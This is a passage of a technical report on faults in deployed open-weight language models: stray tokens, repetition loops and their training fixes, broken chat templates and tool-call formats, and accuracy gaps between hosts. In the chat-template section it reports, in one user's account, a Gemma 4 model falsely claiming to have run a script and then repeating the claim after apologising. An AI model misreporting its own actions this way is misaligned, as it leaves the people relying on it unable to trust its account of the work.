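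A stray character does much more harm in code than in prose. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that "极" often appeared in file paths when an agent added functions to an existing file. One wrong character makes a path point to a file that doesn't exist. The user ticked the box for faults that make Cursor unusable.

The weights are the most likely cause, because the fault appeared on several hosts, including DeepSeek's own service. A mistake in one company's engine wouldn't affect the others, and DeepSeek presumably ran its model as intended. Precision or sampling settings may still have made the fault more common on some hosts than on others, but no one seems to have published a comparison.

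In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, alexchenyu had already reported the same character in a quantized copy of an earlier DeepSeek model, where it appeared mostly with English prompts of more than 50,000 tokens. Alexchenyu suspected that quantization had caused a mismatch between the tokenizer and the weights. That might explain the character in that copy, but V3.1 also produced it on DeepSeek's own service.

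The stray tokens are another reason to doubt that token numbers were mixed up. IT Services Circle listed three that turned up in the wrong places: the English word "extreme" (number 15075), the simplified character "极" (2577) and the traditional form "極" (16411). All three have the same meaning, though their numbers are far apart. A misaligned tokenizer would more likely produce unrelated words, so the model had probably learned something wrong about that meaning.

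The AI researcher Huang Zhewei had seen R1-0528 end long stretches of repetition with "极", as if the character were a signal to stop. He suspected that DeepSeek hadn't fully cleaned its training data, and that some of it contained long arrays with the phrase "极长" ("extremely long"). Reinforcement learning could then have taught the model to use the character to end a long list. This explanation fits the earlier sightings and the frequency of the problem in code. But nobody outside DeepSeek can search the training data for the phrase, and as far as is known, the company has not confirmed any cause.

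Some users tried to suppress the character with prompt instructions. A host could do it more reliably by setting the scores of all three tokens to minus infinity, which many engines allow. The model then can't produce them, even in a Chinese text that needs them. And if the weights make a strange token likely at that point, the next most likely token may also be wrong.

DeepSeek released a new checkpoint, V3.1-Terminus, on September 22, 32 days after V3.1. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) promised "no more random chars" and fewer mix-ups between Chinese and English. Its model card is more cautious and speaks only of "reducing" mixed text and occasional abnormal characters. The card also compares the benchmark scores of the two versions:

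| Benchmark | V3.1 | Terminus |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research in English) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| Terminal-bench (command-line tasks) | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2091 | 2046 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 76.3 | 76.1 |

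The Decoder's *Deepseek's hybrid reasoning model V3.1-Terminus delivers higher scores on tool-based agent tasks* pointed to a possible trade-off, since the model got better at searching the English web and slightly worse at searching the Chinese one. The Chinese score fell by 4.2 points, about half as much as the English score rose. DeepSeek notes in the model card that it also changed the search agent's template and tools, so neither change in the search scores necessarily comes from the weights. The lower Chinese score therefore doesn't establish that training the model to keep its languages apart made it worse at Chinese research.

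None of these benchmarks measures how often "极" appears. A model could score 68.4 on SWE-bench Verified and still corrupt one path in a thousand. DeepSeek did not publish how often the fault occurs in either version.

Terminus probably fixed the bug, at least well enough that people stopped complaining, but the main evidence is only that there seem to be no public reports of the character in its output. The Cursor user wrote that Terminus had fixed the bug and asked Cursor to adopt the new model. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes a small test in which the new model wrote five timer programs without the fault, but that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault in up to 45% of programs.

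Anyone with enough hardware could still measure the improvement, because both sets of weights are public. They could run a large collection of correct programs through each version and add up the probability it assigns to the three tokens at every position where they don't belong. If the total is 0.01 for a program of 1,000 tokens, the model would insert one of the tokens in about 1% of the similar programs it writes. This works even for a fault too rare to show up in a few thousand samples, but the test would need prompts as long as those that triggered the fault.

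Terminus also came with a known fault. Some of its parameters don't follow the number format that DeepSeek uses for 8-bit scaling factors, and DeepSeek promises in the model card to correct this in a later model. A user of V3.1 had asked about odd scaling values in what appears to be the same part of the network. DeepSeek evidently released the fix for "极" without waiting to repair this fault.

### Tokens that models can't repeat

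Glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave oddly when they appear in a prompt, are another source of strange text. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer's vocabulary was built from a different collection of text than the model was trained on, so some tokens rarely or never appeared in training.

Willison, in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes a test in which a tester goes through the vocabulary one token at a time and instructs the model to repeat each token and nothing else. Given " Nameeee", with a space in front, DeepSeek's model sometimes returned an emoji or a mathematical expression. The original investigation, *anomalous tokens in deepseek v3 and r1*, covered about 70,000 of the roughly 128,000 tokens. A reader suggested that fragments such as "eredWriter", which almost always follow one particular token, might cause trouble because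 DeepSeek also trains its models to predict two tokens ahead. The discussion includes no test of this idea.

A developer can run the repetition test on an entire vocabulary before release, since each request is only a few words long. The test probably wouldn't have caught the fault in V3.1, because "极" is an ordinary character that appears very often in a Chinese model's training data, and the model was producing it when no one had typed it.

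### Published loop rates

Few developers publish how often their models loop. Mistral AI did for Mistral Small 3.2, a June 2025 update. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, Mistral halved the rate of "infinite generations" on difficult, long and repetitive prompts. Featherless AI gives the rates as 2.11% for Small 3.1 and 1.29% for Small 3.2, which is a reduction of 39%, somewhat less than half.

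The difference may also be partly chance, depending on the size of the test. The card's table describes the test only as internal and doesn't give its size. With 1,000 prompts per model, these rates would mean 21 loops against 13, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. A gap of this size would need about 1,900 prompts per model to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

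Some users still found the new version repetitive. In July, the developer ConicCat released a copy trained further, mainly to repeat less (Featherless AI, *Mistral Small 3.2 AntiRep 24B*, 2025). Mistral's recommended temperature may have contributed to the problem. Willison noted that it was 0.15, far below the usual 0.7, and low temperatures make it harder for a model to stop repeating itself.

Liquid AI has published more detail. For a small model that runs on phones, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives the loop rate after each stage of training. It later reported results for a larger model and for Qwen3.5-4B, which another company made:

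| Model | Before | After | When the fix came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 2.11% | 1.29% | After release |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 15.74% | 0.36% | Before release |
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early checkpoint | 10.2% | 1.4% | Before release |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.9% | 1% | After release, by Liquid AI |

The rows don't show which developer's models loop least, because each test used its own prompts and Qwen3.5-4B's rates are for greedy decoding, the worst case. Comparisons within a row are more useful, and Liquid AI's reductions are far too large to be chance unless its tests were tiny. Because Qwen3.5-4B's weights are open, an outside company was able to find the fault, repair a copy and publish the code for the repair.

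### Remedies and what they cost

The quickest remedy is to raise the temperature, and the Hugging Face pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a setting high enough to avoid loops. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap. At high temperatures their student models mostly stopped looping, but the probabilities they had learned were still wrong. As a result, they still wrote much longer answers than the teacher, and users pay for the extra tokens.

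A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. In the common version, the engine divides a positive score by a number slightly above one, such as 1.05. Suppose the right next token in a program is part of a variable name from an earlier line and has a score of 20, while a wrong token that hasn't appeared yet has a score of 15.4. At a temperature of 1.0, the wrong token has a 1% chance of being chosen. The penalty reduces the 20 to 19.05, which raises that chance to 2.5%. Code constantly repeats names and brackets, so this risk recurs throughout a program. A penalty of this size also won't stop a loop if the repeated token leads by ten points.

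In *Iteration 30 solve RL collapse*, the programmer ironbar describes a similar side effect. During reinforcement learning, the model gave long, repetitive answers, so ironbar added a repetition penalty and then also saw gibberish. The log doesn't include a controlled comparison, so the penalty may not have been the cause.

A host can also stop a loop as soon as software detects it. This saves computing time, but the user still has no answer, and a second attempt may loop again. Duan and colleagues tried to give an earlier warning by monitoring the model's internal activations. Their method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a signal has risen above its normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It takes a series of strange sentences to trigger the alarm. The method needs access to the activations, which a host has but its customers don't. The researchers designed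 it only for statement loops.

Changing the weights takes more work but can remove the cause. Adding good examples may not be enough. When Liquid AI trained its phone model on written-out reasoning, the loop rate fell only from 15.74% to 14.98%. The company then used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the rate fell to 4.32%. For each prompt, it generated five answers with random sampling and one with greedy decoding. If any of them looped, it used a looping one as the worse answer, however good the rest of the text was.

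Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for repeated n-grams early in training, brought the rate of looping down to 0.36%. The table of stages doesn't show how much of that drop came from the penalty. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write many complete answers. The developer has to set the penalty carefully, because if it's too strong, the model might learn to avoid the repetition that code and tables need.

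Liquid AI's newer method trains the model on only one token position in each answer. The model writes answers to prompts that provoke loops, and the method finds the token where the first repetition starts. It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 other tokens that the model already scored as plausible there, while keeping all other scores close to their old values. For the larger LFM2.5 model, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight graphics processors, and training took another one or two hours on a single processor. An engineer could complete both steps within a day of the first complaint, though testing the result would take longer.

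Liquid AI stopped training early, when the new tokens beat the old one in 35% of the examples, because it found that training further tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even with the right stopping point, other tokens sometimes began to start loops, and a second round was necessary. The developers of *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, have since added the method to their training, between training on written examples and reinforcement learning.

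Benchmark scores rose for both models that Liquid AI repaired this way. Liquid AI attributes the whole gain to the removal of loops, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. This is good evidence that the models had been looping on some problems they could otherwise have solved. After the repair, both models did best at temperatures near zero and got worse towards 1.0. For models like these, a high recommended temperature may have been mainly a way to avoid loops, so an operator who installs a repaired checkpoint should retest the old sampling settings.

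## Faults in chat templates and tool-call formats

A model with sound weights can still loop or abandon a task if its chat template formats the conversation in a way the model didn't see in training. These faults mostly affect conversations with tool calls. They are easy to repair because the template is a small text file. Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight family released in spring 2026, is a well-documented case. In mid-August, the largest version's files totaled 62.6 GB, including 18.7 kB for the template, according to Hugging Face's *gemma-4-31B-it*. By then, Google had corrected the template four times since the release without changing the weights.

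### One tool call as the model receives it

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London, and the model has a weather tool. The harness stores the conversation as a list of messages, and the template turns that list into one continuous text. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* works through this example. The text contains, in order:

1. A marker that opens a turn, the word "system", a marker that switches thinking on, and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." A description of the tool follows between two tool markers, and another marker closes the turn.
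2. The opening marker again, the word "user", the question, and the closing marker.
3. The opening marker, the word "model", and the model's reasoning between two thought markers.
4. The tool call, between two call markers: call:get_current_temperature{location:London}. A special quotation marker stands on each side of "London".
5. The result, between two result markers, in the same style: the temperature is 15 and the weather is sunny.
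6. The answer, "The temperature in London is 15 degrees and it is sunny.", and the closing marker.

Items 3 to 6 form a single turn. The model writes the reasoning and the call, then stops at the marker that opens the result. The harness runs the tool and sends everything back, and the model continues from there.

A parser, such as the one vLLM provides for Gemma 4, splits the model's raw output into reasoning, tool calls and visible text. The harness stores these pieces, and the chat template reassembles them in the prompt for the next step. If the rebuilt text differs from what the model wrote, the model continues from a slightly wrong history. Each model family has its own format (OpenAI's gpt-oss models use Harmony), so engineers have to get the parsing and reassembly right for each one.

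### Missing, doubled and misplaced markers

In *Preserve the correct ordering of content and tool calls*, the user yzong-rh reported two faults in the chat template of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. If a program stored a call and its result as two assistant messages, the template wrote the result's opening marker twice. If the model had written text before the call, the template moved that text after the result and added an extra end-of-turn marker.

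In yzong-rh's example, a user asks what a price-to-earnings ratio is and what NVIDIA's is now. The model explains the ratio, promises to look up the figure and calls a tool. When the result comes back, the rebuilt text has the figure before the explanation and the promise, and the turn ends there. The model therefore appears to have promised to look up a figure it already had, and then stopped.

In a Hugging Face discussion of the 31-billion-parameter model, a user traced the misplaced text to a field that Google and OpenAI use differently. In Google's guide, text stored with a tool call is a comment on the result, while in OpenAI's widely used message format it is the model's reason for making the call. The user found that the misplaced text sometimes led to invalid reasoning at the next step, especially in the 26-billion-parameter model.

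Another user in that discussion reported that a model falsely said it had run a script, apologised when challenged, and then did the same thing again. A different user wrote that the model almost always stopped after one successful tool call, even when its reasoning included a plan for a second. Nobody showed that the misplaced text caused all of these failures. The first of these users later installed a template from vLLM's guide, which solved the problem in one coding harness but not in two others.

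### Earlier reasoning dropped or kept

In its guide, Google tells developers to remove the model's reasoning from finished turns but keep it between tool calls while a turn is still running. But Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 with earlier reasoning left in the conversation, according to *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a Hugging Face page by the user nrrso. A harness that always removes earlier reasoning would therefore be wrong for Qwen3.8.

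A chat template can keep too much of a model's reasoning or too little. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reported that the template recommended in vLLM's guide dropped reasoning during tool calls, although Google says to keep it. The user fixed this by switching back to the default template.

Breaking the rule on purpose may sometimes help. In May, jscott3201 (2026) published *custom_pub_chat_template_gemma4.jinja*, a modified Gemma 4 template for coding agents that keeps the reasoning from finished turns if those turns included tool calls. Without that reasoning, jscott3201 argued, the prompt doesn't show why the model made its earlier calls, and after two or three turns the model starts sending calls with empty arguments. This is plausible, but jscott3201 gave no failure rates and relied partly on a similar report about Qwen3.6. Google's own template has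 had the same option since July, on by default, though Google's guide says Gemma 4 was not explicitly trained on prompts that include this reasoning.

The best measurement points the other way. ManniX-ITA, in *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, ran an agent task with 24 random seeds for each version of the template and counted runs that looped or never ended:

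| Template | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Google's original | 9 of 24 |
| Google's proposed repair, reasoning from finished turns kept | 7 of 24 |
| Google's proposed repair, that option off | 9 of 24 |
| All earlier reasoning removed | 0 of 24 |

The difference between nine and seven failures could easily be chance, but a split as uneven as nine and zero would occur only about 0.2% of the time if removing the reasoning made no difference. Accumulated reasoning also gives the model more of its own text to copy, which fits what is known about how loops start. But ManniX-ITA tested only one derivative of Gemma 4, which had some of its sub-networks pruned, and the pruning may have made it more prone to loops. The successful version also removes reasoning between tool calls, which Google's guide forbids. Someone would have to repeat the test on Google's own weights before recommending this version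 for general use.

### Arguments in the wrong form

Many programs store a tool call's arguments as a JSON string because OpenAI's message format does. Gemma's template was written for a structured object. It wrapped a string in its own braces, producing call:fn{{"city":"Tokyo"}}, with doubled braces and ordinary quotation marks. According to jscott3201, the model usually still gives a plausible response, so the fault looks like a poor model.

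A malformed tool call can cause more failures as a session continues. *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a forum thread, describes how the call enters the history and the model imitates it. The parser can't read the imitation, so the harness retries with the bad call still in the prompt. The user sees an agent that worked well at first and then keeps failing at the same step.

Empty values caused a less noticeable version of the same problem. An optional argument with no value should appear as "null", but the template wrote "None", Python's equivalent. Coding tools have many optional arguments, so this could happen often.

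Parsing the string in the template would work in only some engines, because the standard template language has no function for it. nrrso points out that vLLM adds one and llama.cpp doesn't. In July, Google chose instead to have the template stop with a clear error message. That gives the harness's developer something to fix, but an agent that previously kept running, though poorly, now stops.

### Why short tests pass

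All these faults are in the code that rebuilds earlier reasoning, tool calls and tool results. That code never runs in a benchmark where the model gives one answer to each question. ManniX-ITA reported 92.07% on the coding test HumanEval+ with the altered template and gave no score for the original, but both templates produce the same text for a single request, so a comparison wasn't necessary.

Suppose a template fault gives the model a 2% chance of failing at each step after the first. It would then fail on no one-step tasks, 11% of seven-step tasks (1 − 0.98⁶) and 63% of fifty-step tasks (1 − 0.98⁴⁹). The true figures for long tasks would probably be higher, because each malformed call stays in the history and makes the next one more likely. A user in *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)* described the same pattern, with short tasks working fine but tool calls failing silently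 in long ones.

### Gemma 4's four repairs

| Merged | Subject of the repair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Between release and May 22 | Prefix-preserving tool calls | New messages should leave the text of earlier calls unchanged, so that the engine can reuse its stored results |
| Between release and May 22 | System instructions and tool calls | The template handles both differently |
| Between release and May 22 | Images in tool results | The template marks where an image from a tool belongs |
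| July 15 | Null values, string arguments, reasoning, turn markers | Several faults in long tool sessions |

The July repair, which Google described on Hugging Face, was the largest. Besides the changes to reasoning and arguments, it made every opened turn close properly when one assistant message follows another. It also stopped the template from crashing on an empty conversation or on a tool result whose identifier matched no call.

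Users had found most of these faults earlier. On May 23, jscott3201 published a working repair, a template based on Google's version from the day before. Its notes list problems with string arguments, missing reasoning and null values, and cite an older discussion about unbalanced turn markers. Google's own repair came more than seven weeks later. The remaining difference is that jscott3201's template turns thinking on by default, because some harnesses silently discard the setting that enables it, while Google's leaves it off.

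After the July update, Google published new scores for the 31-billion-parameter model, which appear in The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Function calls, in single requests and longer conversations | 74.2% | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 25.8% | +4.5 |
| Tau2, airline | Customer service with tools | 84.0% | +2.0 |
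| Tau2, retail | Customer service with tools | 77.6% | +3.1 |
| Tau2, telecom | Customer service with tools | 62.7% | +10.1 |

The weights were the same, so retraining can't explain the gains. The new template probably explains most of them, if Google used the same engine and settings both times. The score on the benchmark with many short tasks barely changed, as one would expect. The figures have no margins of error, so the smaller changes may be noise. Some users complained, reasonably, that Google should have called the result Gemma 4.1, because two people who both say they run "Gemma 4 31B" may get scores ten points apart on the same test.

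Two of the repairs needed further work. One had added a placeholder for images returned by tools, but put it after the marker that closes the tool's result. A user who proposed a correction on Hugging Face tested this by giving the model a picture of a checkerboard and forcing it to call a tool. The model failed in 58 of 60 runs with a dark board and 25 of 60 with a light one. Moving the placeholder inside the result reduced both counts to zero. In most failures the model left out the marker that opens a call and began with "call:", so the parser didn't recognise the call and the tool never ran.

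The other unfinished repair is keeping the prefix stable. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, reported on Hugging Face that after the model's reasoning, the template added a line break that the model hadn't written. From that point on, the rebuilt text no longer matched the engine's stored results. In his log, the engine could reuse only 1,141 of 1,541 tokens and had to process the rest again. This can make an agent much slower when the conversation contains large files.

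Luciano Martins, who worked on Google's template, replied that he had already tried removing the line break and that scores on tool benchmarks had dropped by 7% or more. The drop suggests that the training examples contained the line break, but then it's odd that the model didn't produce it in Gerganov's runs. Gerganov acknowledged that llama.cpp might be at fault and suggested trying other engines. On July 20, Google added a description of how programs should read the model's replies. Another user noticed that the description omits the line break and asked for consistency, whatever was decided.

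### Qwen3.8-27B and Mistral Medium 3.5

The official template for Qwen3.8-27B failed more visibly. According to nrrso, it stops with the message "Can only get item pairs from a mapping" if a program sends tool arguments as a string. It also doesn't accept the "developer" messages that harnesses such as Codex send, and it rejects some prompts in which an agent continues without a new question from the user. Nrrso took the fixes for the last two problems from a template that Unsloth distributes with its compressed copy of the model.

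The official template also raises an error if a program asks for "high" reasoning effort, because its top level is named "xhigh". A user reported this error on Hugging Face in response to a proposed change that added only "medium". The error at least alerts the user to the problem, whereas GLM-5.3's template silently uses its highest level in place of unknown ones.

Unofficial fixed templates differ in their default reasoning effort. Nrrso keeps the official default of "xhigh" to stay close to what the model was trained on. Another template, described in Hugging Face's *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, changes the default to "medium" because the model often used up its token limit on reasoning before it answered. Someone who installs the second template gets shorter reasoning along with the bug fixes, and may find the model more reliable but less capable on hard problems.

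In another Hugging Face discussion, users complained that tool calls still failed in Qwen3.8-27B, as they had in Qwen3.6. They shared a corrected template but no measurements, so it's unclear how many of these failures it prevents.

An error in Mistral Medium 3.5's configuration file broke generation in long contexts, a problem that looks similar to a template fault but is unrelated to the template. Hugging Face's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF* records that a setting for YaRN, a method for stretching a model's position encoding over longer texts, was 1.0 instead of 0.0. Mistral corrected the file, but copies that others had already converted kept the old value.

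Users have trouble telling the two kinds of fault apart because both appear in long chats but not in short ones. In *Failure to initiate the reasoning process*, a user of Gemma 4 31B reported that the model stopped reasoning once a conversation reached about 30,000 tokens, and couldn't tell whether the template, llama.cpp or the model was responsible. Comparing the prompt's tokens with the reference would show whether an altered template was involved.

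### How outsiders find these faults

The search for these faults often starts with a minor symptom. In January 2025, Simon Willison kept seeing a stray end-of-message marker in answers from Microsoft's Phi-4. He reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth then found a mistake in the tokenizer's definition and another in the chat template.

With such a clue, an engineer can compare the suspect software's tokens, and then its next-token probabilities, with those of the reference implementation. The difference can be small. In Gerganov's log, the two token sequences were identical except for one extra token, 107, which is a line break.

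If the reference template is wrong, neither comparison will reveal the error. The weights provide some independent evidence, because a model assigns high probability to text in its training format. The usual measure is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct next token.

A proposal on Hugging Face describes a fault in the templates of the two largest Gemma 4 models: with thinking off, they put an empty pair of thought markers before each new answer but left it out of earlier answers. When the proposal's author trained on answers without the pair, the loss on the first word of an answer was about 12.5, a probability of roughly one in 270,000. Adding the pair reduced the loss to between 2 and 3, a probability of 5 to 14%.

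The model evidently predicted the markers at that position. Google's guide supports this, since it recommends adding the empty pair when training the larger models on examples without reasoning. It is less clear whether leaving the markers out of old turns does much harm in an ordinary chat, because the author measured training loss, not answer quality.

### Tests that could catch them earlier

Before each release, a developer can render a set of conversations and compare the tokens with a saved copy that has already been checked. The set has to include awkward cases, such as a null argument, an image in a tool result, text alongside a tool call, and a second request after a tool session. The test suite for jscott3201's template has 21 cases, which check that the output is identical to Google's wherever the author didn't mean to change it.

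A related test checks that R(m₁, …, mₖ), the token sequence for the first k messages, is a prefix of R(m₁, …, mₖ₊₁), the sequence after one more message is added. Some templates fail this test by design. Gemma's guide, for example, requires removing old reasoning when the user starts a new turn, which changes the earlier text. Someone therefore has to decide which failures are faults.

Automatic checkers can also miss faults. In a proposal on Hugging Face, the user dimondev reported that a later user message made Gemma's template drop the reasoning behind earlier tool calls, which invalidated about 27% of the engine's stored prefix. The checker ChatLint reported this as an error for a smaller Gemma model but reported no errors for the 31-billion-parameter model, because another warning had hidden the same problem.

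ManniX-ITA's test is simpler and takes a minute. It puts a nonsense word into the reasoning of an earlier step, renders the conversation and fails the template if the word appears. The test assumes that a template should drop earlier reasoning, so it fails any template that follows Google's guide, which says to keep reasoning between tool calls.

An engineer can test the parser and template together by running the model's raw tokens through the parser, rendering the stored message with the template, and comparing the result with the original. This would reveal Gerganov's extra line break. The comparison needs to include token IDs as well as text, because a marker encoded as ordinary characters looks the same on screen as one encoded as a special token. The test will still pass if the parser and the template make matching mistakes.

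**Checking calls against a schema.** Each tool comes with a schema, a formal list of its arguments and their types. A program can check that every call uses a declared tool, includes the required arguments and gives each the right type. This would catch a string in place of an object, or the mismatch in Google's guide, where the weather tool is called get_current_temperature in the declaration and get_current_weather in the stored history. It would miss a call for the weather in Paris when the user asked about London. An empty set of arguments would also pass if all of them are optional. The check can't catch a model that claims to have run a script without calling any tool, because it only examines calls.

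None of these tests can establish what the training data looked like. The user who reported the misplaced text found two repairs that seemed to work, one that started a new turn and one that moved the text before the call, and had to ask Google which was correct. The model's developer can look up the answer, but everyone else has to run long agent tasks many times with each version. Even ManniX-ITA's 24 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 12%.

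## The same weights on different hosts

A corrected template helps only the customers of hosts that install it. Each host also chooses its own engine, precision and limits, so the same prompt can get a good answer from one host and a poor one from another, even if both load the same checkpoint. Users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b encountered such differences within days of its release in August 2025.

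### What a host can change

The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models and their hosts, lists quantization, sampling defaults, token limits and parsers among the causes of differences between hosts.

Quantization slightly changes the model's probabilities at every step, so a longer answer is more likely to differ from the one the original model would give. Suppose rounding changes one token in 2,000. A 200-token answer then has a 90% chance of coming out the same, but a 20,000-token chain of reasoning will almost certainly differ somewhere. It may still reach the right answer, so a host has to test many problems to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

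An old engine version may lack a fix or ignore a setting it doesn't recognise. A host can also corrupt the model's input by using the wrong template, or its output by using the wrong parser. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported that a hosted gpt-oss-120b returned an end-of-answer marker as visible text and omitted the separate field for the model's reasoning.

Length limits do the most harm to reasoning models, because the answer comes last. If the engine stops the model while it is still thinking, the user gets no answer. Before Willison could run OpenAI's mathematics test for gpt-oss on his own computer in LM Studio, he had to raise the program's default limit of 4,096 tokens.

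A host's default settings matter whenever a customer leaves a setting out. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, traced a significant portion of the complaints about strange benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model to the wrong sampling settings. Its own API now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is thinking.

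### gpt-oss in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. It had tested whether people could retrain gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses, but it could not test every host's software. Its guide, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, gives three reasons why the models were hard to serve. The models use OpenAI's own conversation format, Harmony. They can call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so a host has to return that reasoning to the customer's program, and the program must send it back with the next request. And OpenAI published most of the weights only in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that was still fairly new, so hosts had to adapt engine code written for other models.

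On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2025) was benchmarking four hosts. The next day, *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* (Durner, 2025) mentioned a user's test in which Groq did particularly badly and Together.ai came first. By August 12, Durner was reporting low scores for Amazon and Microsoft's Azure.

Havard Ihle ran both models on a benchmark called WeirdML, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted his scores in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. When OpenRouter chose the host, mostly Groq, the large model scored 35.5% and the small one 30.0%. On Fireworks, they scored 40.2% and 35.9%. So the small model on Fireworks did about as well as the large one on the hosts OpenRouter chose. Ihle didn't say how many runs the scores came from.

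Artificial Analysis then ran a larger comparison on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. It ran the whole contest 32 times on each host, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, published the results on August 15 and added an update on August 20:

| Host | Median score, first results | Problems solved | Median score, August 20 |
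|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 28 | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 27 | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 26 | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 25 | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 24 | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | 11 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | | 83.3% |

Microsoft's Lucas Pickup attributed Azure's score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Customers who had asked for high effort got shorter reasoning and no error message. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure scored as well as the top hosts.

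CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and had advertised that they keep the original models' accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 11 out of 30. Groq's score had also risen by August 20. Willison attributes the new results to fixes that hosts had made since the first run, but doesn't say what Groq had fixed. Amazon had offered no explanation by August 15, and its score was no better on August 20. In a later post, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner reported that Amazon had trailed the best host by 6.3 points on a science test and 4.9 on an instruction-following test, but noted that its scores had since improved.

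### How much of the gap could be chance

Thirty problems run 32 times give 960 answers. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 960) ≈ 0.0097

or about one percentage point. The true figure is probably lower, because problems differ in difficulty. The model solves some almost every time, and those add hardly any noise. For the difference between two hosts, the standard error is √2 times as large, about 1.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three points in the averages.

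The published figures are medians, however, which Artificial Analysis shows with the quartiles and the best and worst runs. A median changes in steps of one problem, or 3.3 points, so two hosts with nearly equal averages can have medians 3.3 points apart. Parasail's 90.0% and the drop in Amazon's score from 83.3% to 80.0% are therefore weak evidence of a fault. But Azure was four problems behind the leaders, which chance can't plausibly explain.

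The one-point figure applies only to these 30 problems. Someone who wants to predict a host's score on other problems of the same kind has to treat the 30 as a small sample. If v is the variance of the success rate from problem to problem, then

SE² = v/30 + (0.09 − v)/960

If the model always solves 27 of the problems and never solves the other three, v is 0.09 and the standard error is √(0.09/30), or 5.5 points. More runs wouldn't reduce it, because every run would give the same result. Most real cases fall between 1 and 5.5 points. The contest doesn't use tool calls, so it can't show how well a host handles them, however many problems it includes.

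### Checks that hosts and customers can run

OpenAI published a compatibility test that covers tool calls. A host or customer runs a script that sends requests requiring a tool, then checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the response has the right structure. A host passes if it has no invalid requests and scores more than 90% on both pass@k, the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k, the share that succeed in all k.

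A high pass^k is much harder to achieve than a high pass@k. If each attempt succeeds 97% of the time and k is 5, pass@5 is almost 100%, but pass^5 is 0.97⁵, or 86%, and the host fails. This is a sensible standard for agents, which may make dozens of calls in one task. OpenAI calls the script a smoke test and recommends running full benchmarks as well.

Reference scores can also be wrong. Fireworks AI, which sells access to gpt-oss, found a bug in the model's tokenizer code and sent a correction to the public project. It then ran tool-calling tests, and the scores led it to believe that OpenAI had under-reported its own by 5 to 10%. Fireworks conceded that a different test setup might explain the gap.

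**The Endpoint Accuracy Index.** In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a broader test of hosts. It runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and expresses each host's score as a percentage of this reference. The index is the average of three parts:

| Part | Questions | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (from BFCL) | 500 | 3 |
| Scientific reasoning (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 250 | 10 |
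| Recall from long documents | 25 | 10 |

On the tool-call part, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% while the reference scored 37%. A host with only this fault would get 59% of the reference score on that part and 100% on the other two, for an index of 86%. A customer who uses the model only for tools would be badly misled by the index, so it's worth looking at each part separately.

For GLM-5.2, the main problem was a cap on output length. The hosts with the tightest caps scored half the reference or less on scientific reasoning, because they cut the model off before it had finished. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Across the models, hosts with low scores generally produced shorter outputs, and the worst hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference. Customers can check output length themselves, since most hosts bill by the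 token.

More than a year after gpt-oss came out, its hosts still differed widely. These are the results on October 25, 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*:

| Host | Share of the reference score |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% |
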